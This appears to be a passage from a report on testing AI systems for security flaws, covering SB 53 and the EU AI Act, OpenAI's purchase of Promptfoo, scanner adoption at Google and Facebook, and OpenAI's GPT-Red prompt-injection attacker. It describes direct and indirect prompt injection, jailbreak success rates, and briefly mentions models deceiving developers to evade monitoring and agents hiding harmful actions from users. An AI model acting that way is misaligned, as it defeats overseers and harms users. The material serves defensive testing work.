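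| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since August 2025 | Evaluate the model, including documented adversarial testing; reduce the risks | Probably not, though it could be part of the testing |

None of these duties would apply to the bank, because they are for developers of very powerful models. SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If an address leaked, the bank would face the same kind of general consumer-protection and data-security law that Equifax did.

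California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to describe how it handles ten subjects, including its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, its use of outside evaluators and its response to incidents. When the developer releases a new model, it must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by disclosing that.

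SB 53 doesn't prescribe any particular test or passing grade. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The advocacy group also complains that a company can drop a commitment just by publishing a new policy. It can, but the law requires it to publish a justification within 30 days.

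SB 53 also forbids all developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers from making such statements about how they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable under the circumstances. If a developer announces that its scan found little danger, but its own staff have recorded that the judge misses most failures, it would have a hard time defending the announcement as reasonable.

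A bad test result doesn't by itself trigger the duty to report an incident. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count as a critical safety incident, but not if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke that behavior. The exception seems sensible, because a duty to report every such result would discourage developers from running the tests.

Penalties under SB 53 are small for the large developers it covers. Amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. One maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of any such developer's yearly revenue.

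The New York legislature first passed a stricter bill than California's. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised it in 2025 for requiring reasonable safety protocols, which would have given regulators a standard for judging a developer's testing. The group was describing the bill before it became the final law, whose main published duties look much like California's.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a scan. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing aimed at identifying and reducing those risks. An automated scan could do some of this evaluation and testing, but a fixed list of old prompts would hardly be state of the art, and the article also requires risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity. Under the Act's timetable,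 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Illinois's audits will probably do the most to limit self-assessment, because someone other than the developer has to examine the evidence. Their effect will depend on what auditors check. An auditor who only confirms that the developer ran the scans it promised would have found no problem at Equifax on March 15, 2017, when the company's scans missed the Apache Struts vulnerability behind its data breach.

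### When a developer owns the scanner

Promptfoo has the most GitHub stars of the open-source AI red-teaming tools on Agent Security Index's list. Its founders reported in March 2026 that teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on it. That month OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying the company, and by November Promptfoo was part of OpenAI. A leading AI developer now owns a tool that customers use to test both its models and its rivals' models.

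OpenAI plans to build the scanner into Frontier, its platform for creating AI "coworkers". It promises reports that help customers document their tests and meet "governance, risk, and compliance expectations", which could be very convenient for a bank. If the bank's agent leaked an address, though, one company would have supplied the model, the platform, the scanner and the record of the scan. The bank might need that record to argue that the model was at fault.

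In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo promise to keep the tool open source and to continue supporting "a diverse range of providers and models". OpenAI also promised to continue the open-source project. So far they seem to have kept their word. In November the code still carried the MIT license, and the latest release was two weeks old. Anyone can read the attacks and the judge's rules in that code, or copy it and maintain a separate version if OpenAI's changes look self-serving. Customers may not be able to check the version inside Frontier in the same way.

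Neither statement describes an arrangement to stop the people who build OpenAI's models from influencing the tests, though that doesn't show that they have tried to. OpenAI has good reason to want a strict scanner, since its reputation suffers when its customers' agents fail. Webster and D'Angelo also expect the product to improve with access to OpenAI's models and research.

The conflict of interest matters more for some results than others. If Promptfoo finds that an OpenAI model leaks addresses, anyone can repeat the attack and read the reply, so who owns the tool doesn't matter. A scan that finds no problems, or a table showing that OpenAI's model beats a competitor's, is harder to trust because a small change to the attacks or the judge could favor the owner without anyone falsifying results.

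Like OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA sell AI products and maintain scanners. Security companies that own scanners have the opposite incentive, since they may gain when a scan finds many problems. Zscaler announced in 2025 that it was buying the red-teaming firm SPLX, and its competitor CrowdStrike agreed in November 2026 to buy Dreadnode. A customer can guard against either bias by running a second scanner from an owner with different interests and reading the replies on which the two disagree. An auditor who examines an OpenAI model with Promptfoo would need a similar check, because otherwise part of the independent audit would rest on software that OpenAI controls.

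## When does scanning make a system safer?

In 2006, Google began running a scanner called FindBugs over its entire codebase every night and listing the results on a dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs in Google's Java code, but engineers rarely looked at the dashboard, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018). The dashboard mixed new findings with old ones, and visiting it interrupted engineers' usual work.

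In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings in a company-wide campaign. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640, only 16% of those they reviewed. Many of the others were real bugs that weren't important enough to fix.

### Showing findings during code review

Google had more success when it moved the findings into code review. Its Tricorder system (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) posts them as comments on a proposed change while another engineer reviews it. By default, it comments mostly on lines the author has just changed. The reviewer can click "Please fix" or "Not useful", and the author can often apply a suggested repair with a click.

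Google uses these clicks to decide which checks to keep. For each analyzer, meaning each program that produces findings, it calculates

not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks).

Google put an analyzer on probation if its rate reached 10%, and its author had to show progress. Above 25%, Google could turn the analyzer off immediately, though it usually worked with the author first. By 2018 the rule seems to have become stricter, with Google disabling analyzers above 10% until their authors improved them. The rate across all analyzers was typically about 5% in late 2014.

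The rate ignores findings that nobody clicked on. On an average day, Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings, and developers clicked "Please fix" on 716 and "Not useful" on 48. Most of the others were on unchanged lines, where reviewers didn't see them, but Google could not measure how many findings people viewed. Sadowski and colleagues consider the clicks a good signal of "developer annoyance", but annoyance doesn't measure security. A scanner that reported only trivial mistakes could have an excellent rate and miss every serious flaw. Most of Tricorder's findings were about style.

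A better measure is how often a mistake occurs in the codebase before and after a scanner starts checking for it. When Tricorder started flagging one kind of redundant C++ code, the number of instances fell sharply, because developers stopped adding new ones and removed old ones. That mistake is mostly harmless, but a company could count instances of a security flaw the same way.

Facebook saw an even larger change with its scanner Infer. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) reports that the Infer team first ran it every night on the whole Android codebase. They picked 20 to 30 findings and assigned them to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The team thought fewer than 20% of the findings were false positives, but developers fixed almost none of those assigned to them. When the team then had Infer comment on new changes during code review, developers fixed over 70% of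 its findings.

Facebook's developers explained that a finding from a nightly list forces them to stop one task and remember the details of another, and may be about code they no longer work on. During code review, they are already thinking about the code.

The Google and Facebook results are company reports by people who built the tools, and neither company ran a controlled trial. Facebook's comparison also involves different bugs, because the nightly list covered old code, where the worst bugs had probably already been found. When Google surveyed developers about the same kinds of error in new and old code, they considered 74% of those flagged in new code to be real problems, compared with 21% in old code. The difference between old and new code probably explains some of Facebook's jump from almost zero to 70%, but probably not all of it.

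Facebook's results for its security scanner, Zoncolan, are closer to a measure of safety. Zoncolan detected 43.3% of the severe security bugs that the company knew about, more than either manual security reviews or reports from outside researchers. It probably caught a smaller share of all severe bugs, since some escape every method, but it is still worth running because it found more than the other methods did.

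### Rewarding teams for fewer findings

*Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewards make programmers act on findings. The participants were 84 students who built Android games in 14 teams for a university course. The reward was bonus points worth up to one full grade, not money, although the paper's subtitle mentions "micropayments".

Eight teams could earn the bonus by improving their results from security scanners, and six by improving their results from a general code-quality scanner. Every team received both kinds of results, so the groups differed mainly in what the course rewarded. The teams with the security bonus had a median of 0.05 findings per line of code, compared with 0.08 for the others. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.034), but it was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for the stage of the project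 and whether the code ran on the phone or the server.

It is also hard to credit the bonus because the groups' results already differed in the first stage, when nobody could earn one. Judging from the paper's figures, the security-bonus teams' server code averaged about 18 findings at the end of that stage, and the other teams' about 56. The students may have been preparing for later stages, or the groups may have differed from the start, since the researchers assigned whole class sections to each condition and only one of the four instructors taught sections in both.

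The paper also cites a ratio of 4.9 for the security-bonus teams' server code, against 2.7 for the others, as a sign of greater effort. By its own formula, a ratio above 1 means that findings per line rose, so the higher ratio is evidence against greater effort, though the difference was not significant.

Rass and colleagues counted findings, some of which concerned code quality rather than security, and did not test whether anyone could break into the games. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that rewards reduce findings, and it doesn't show that rewards make software more secure. A bonus for improvement also gives teams a reason to add flaws early and remove them later, though the researchers saw no obvious sign of this.

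### Training a model on automated attacks

OpenAI has published detailed before-and-after results for an AI system. In July 2026 it described GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models with prompt injections, which are instructions meant to override those of a model's developer or user. An injection can be direct, in a chat message, or indirect, in something else the model reads, such as a web page or an email.

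GPT-Red was trained against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). It earned a reward when a valid attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

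OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that on the company's hardest test of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. One class of attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model can learn to resist the attacks in its training without becoming much safer against others, so the important tests are the several that OpenAI ran with material it had kept out of training.

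| Test of GPT-5.6 | What was new to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks by GPT-Red | The test settings | 0.05% succeeded |
| Strong attacks, task collections and a whole field (coding by AI agents) that OpenAI had held back | The attacks, the tasks or the field | The model resisted more than 50% in each group, and 89% in the best |
| Indirect attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from a public competition | The scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
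| Attacks that people wrote for that competition in 2025 | The attacks | None succeeded |

The improvement carries over to new attacks, but unevenly. In the most demanding test, OpenAI sorted some of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half, which it had held back. The results overstate how often a typical attack would succeed because OpenAI chose these attacks for their strength. Errors in the automatic grading also keep some scores below 100%.

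The perfect score against human attacks is less impressive than it looks, because people wrote those attacks for older models and could not adjust them to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could adjust its attacks, but GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red. A strong attacker that GPT-5.6 had not trained against, and that could adapt to its replies, would be a harder test than any in the table.

GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-Red. In a smaller controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained defending models against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could try out its attacks first, and a model that kept learning. Defenders trained against the attacker that kept learning were the most robust on tests kept out of training.

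A model can also become harder to attack by refusing more requests. OpenAI reports that it checked for this and found no loss of normal abilities. These are the company's own results, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that independent testing is still needed to learn how well they transfer to other applications.

Indirect attacks remain the larger problem. They succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic. In October, OpenAI reported that the model's successor, GPT-6 Sol, resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the tests are comparable, the attack success rate fell by about a quarter, to 2.87%.

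The bank from the earlier examples could not copy this method by buying a scanner. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and trained it with about as much computing power as it uses for the later training of its main models. OpenAI can also retrain a model that fails, while the bank has to rely on filters, permissions and changes to its own software.

### Does more attacking always help?

Training on more attacks can make AI agents easier to hijack, according to research reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026). A large collection may consist mostly of one attack repeated. Similarly, in OpenAI's early experiments, an attacker facing a single defender often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Training it against many different defenders made its attacks more varied.

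Outside the companies, AISI found in its own tests that experts needed hours instead of minutes to get past a newer model's safeguards. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the increase at about 40-fold for safeguards against biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. Progress elsewhere was uneven.

Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He attributes gains in resistance to investment in engineering, which suggests that deliberate work on defenses helps. But the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from automated attacks and how much from filters or other safeguards.

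### Planting flaws to measure recall

A company can measure a scanner's recall by planting flaws. The bank's engineers could make a private copy of the chatbot, fill it with fake customer records and introduce 20 weaknesses, such as a missing login check. Someone who doesn't know what they planted would then run the scan.

Suppose the scan finds 12 of the 20 planted weaknesses. Its estimated recall is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. If the same scan also finds nine real weaknesses, the bank can estimate that there are 9/0.6 = 15 in total, so about six remain undiscovered.

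This estimate assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. Planted flaws are often easier to find, as the Java scanners' high scores on artificial tests showed. Planting copies of flaws from the company's own past incidents should make the test more realistic.

The online shop experiment is good evidence that planted flaws can expose a weak scanner, since the scanners found between 7 and 21 of the 29 flaws. Rass and colleagues used a simpler version in a trial before their main experiment. They asked students to fix some known flaws and leave others, to check whether the scanners noticed the difference. Neither study tracked whether better-tested scanners led companies to make safer products, but a scanner that finds three times as many flaws should help if somebody fixes them.

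### Checking the judge against people

In the earlier example of a judge's mistakes, the judge flagged 60 of 1,000 replies, and 40 of those were real successes. A person can find this out by reading those 60 replies, but finding the successes the judge missed takes more work.

Suppose the person also reads 200 randomly chosen replies from the other 940 and finds two successes. That suggests the judge missed about nine in all, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 34, so the judge's recall could be from about 54% to 98%. For a release that could expose customers' addresses, reading all 940 may be worth the time.

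Some developers already publish their judge's accuracy. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) reports 92% accuracy for the judge in a test with 25 attacks. At that rate, about two of the 25 verdicts will be wrong on average, so a difference of one or two successful attacks between systems means little. *AVISE* also recommends repeating the whole test.

Checking a judge can directly improve a scan, as it did when researchers cheaply replaced garak's least reliable judges. In OpenAI's test with the competition attacks, the software counted one attack as a success, but human inspection showed that it had failed. Correcting this error improved the model's score, so a careful team would also check a sample of the attacks counted as failures.

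### Publishing the scope and the uncertainty

Accurate scores for the same model can differ widely depending on how many attempts an attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

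How often attacks succeed also depends on the kind of conversation. Promptfoo, a scanner company that OpenAI later bought, tested GPT-5.2. Attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time in conversations with several messages, according to VentureBeat.

Developers differ in how much they disclose about prompt injection testing. In a mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 covered prompt injection in four kinds of use and included results for repeated attempts. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gave one score for one kind of use, and Google had published no injection tests for its Gemini 3 models.

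Disclosure lets a customer assess whether the test resembles their own use, though it doesn't make a model safer by itself. At a minimum, a report should give the version tested, the types of attack, the number of attempts, the judge's measured accuracy, the margin of error and the main things left untested.

### Owners, deadlines and repairs

Giving each finding an owner or a deadline does not guarantee that it gets fixed. Facebook assigned its early Infer findings to named developers, who fixed almost none. Equifax set a 48-hour deadline for its patch but had not named anyone responsible for the vulnerable system.

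One reason an owner may not act is that the finding joins a long queue. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) explains that an engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, so an important finding may get lost among minor ones. Naming another owner doesn't give that person time to fix the problem.

Code review gives each problem an owner and a deadline. The person who wrote the change is responsible for it, and Google's reviewers usually withhold approval until that person has dealt with their comments. A company could do the same for AI findings by scanning each proposed change to a chatbot's instructions or tools and showing new failures to whoever proposed it. Facebook's fix rates make this promising, but applying them to chatbots is an inference.

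After a repair, the team should retest with the original attack and held-back variations. The variations matter because, in the GPT-Red results, GPT-5.6 resisted some groups of held-back attacks much less well than others. The team should also send ordinary requests to check that the chatbot still helps its customers.

OpenAI follows at least part of this procedure. It says in its safety documents for GPT-5.6 that it reproduces reported attacks, adds protections and tests again. It also planned to keep running automated attacks after release, which could catch a repair that later stops working.

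### What human testers add

Software is sometimes better than people at finding attacks. In a copy of the public competition, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find situations or kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

Large groups of people can also try many approaches. In a three-week Gray Swan competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model. An attack counted as successful only if it made the AI agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. A scanner that reads only chat replies could easily miss this.

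Outside testers can get problems fixed. OpenAI reports that AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and that it changed its products in response to some of them. AISI used both manual and automated attacks, so the example supports combining them. A company with a small budget could use a scanner to repeat known attacks and have people test the uses that could do the most harm.

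### One scan in a structured safety argument

A structured safety argument, often called a safety case, connects a claim to the evidence for it and includes what could make the claim wrong. Suppose the bank adds a login check after its failed scan and wants to show that strangers can no longer get customers' addresses. Its argument might look like the following example, which uses invented results.

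| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Someone who has not logged in cannot get a customer's home address from version 14 of the chatbot. |
| Evidence from the software | Two engineers confirmed that the address lookup refuses every request without a login, and attempts to bypass it failed. |
| Evidence from the scan | The 25 attacks that worked before the repair each failed 50 times. Another 300 attacks that the developers had not seen also failed. |
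| Evidence about the judge | The judge caught 45 of 50 address leaks that people had labelled. |
| Assumptions | The bank tested the same model, instructions and tools that it will release. The lookup is the chatbot's only source of addresses. |
| Known gaps | The scan did not cover stolen passwords, uploaded documents or languages other than English. |
| Decision | Launch in English with uploads turned off. The product director reviews the argument after any change, and within three months. |

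The 1,250 repeated attempts are good evidence that the repair stopped the 25 known attacks. The 300 new attacks are better evidence about unknown ones. If the new attacks were independent and the judge catches 90% of leaks, the bank can be 95% confident that similar attacks succeed less than about 1.1% of the time.

A success rate of 1.1% is too high to support the word "cannot", because a stranger who made 100 independent attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of getting an address. The claim therefore depends mostly on the login check, which works whatever the model writes. The scan helps mainly by looking for ways around that check.

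Writing down the assumptions gives a reviewer something specific to check. If an engineer finds that the chatbot can also read old support emails containing addresses, the claim fails, even though every test result is accurate. The bank would have to block that access or put it behind the login too, then plant a fake address in an email and test whether the chatbot reveals it.
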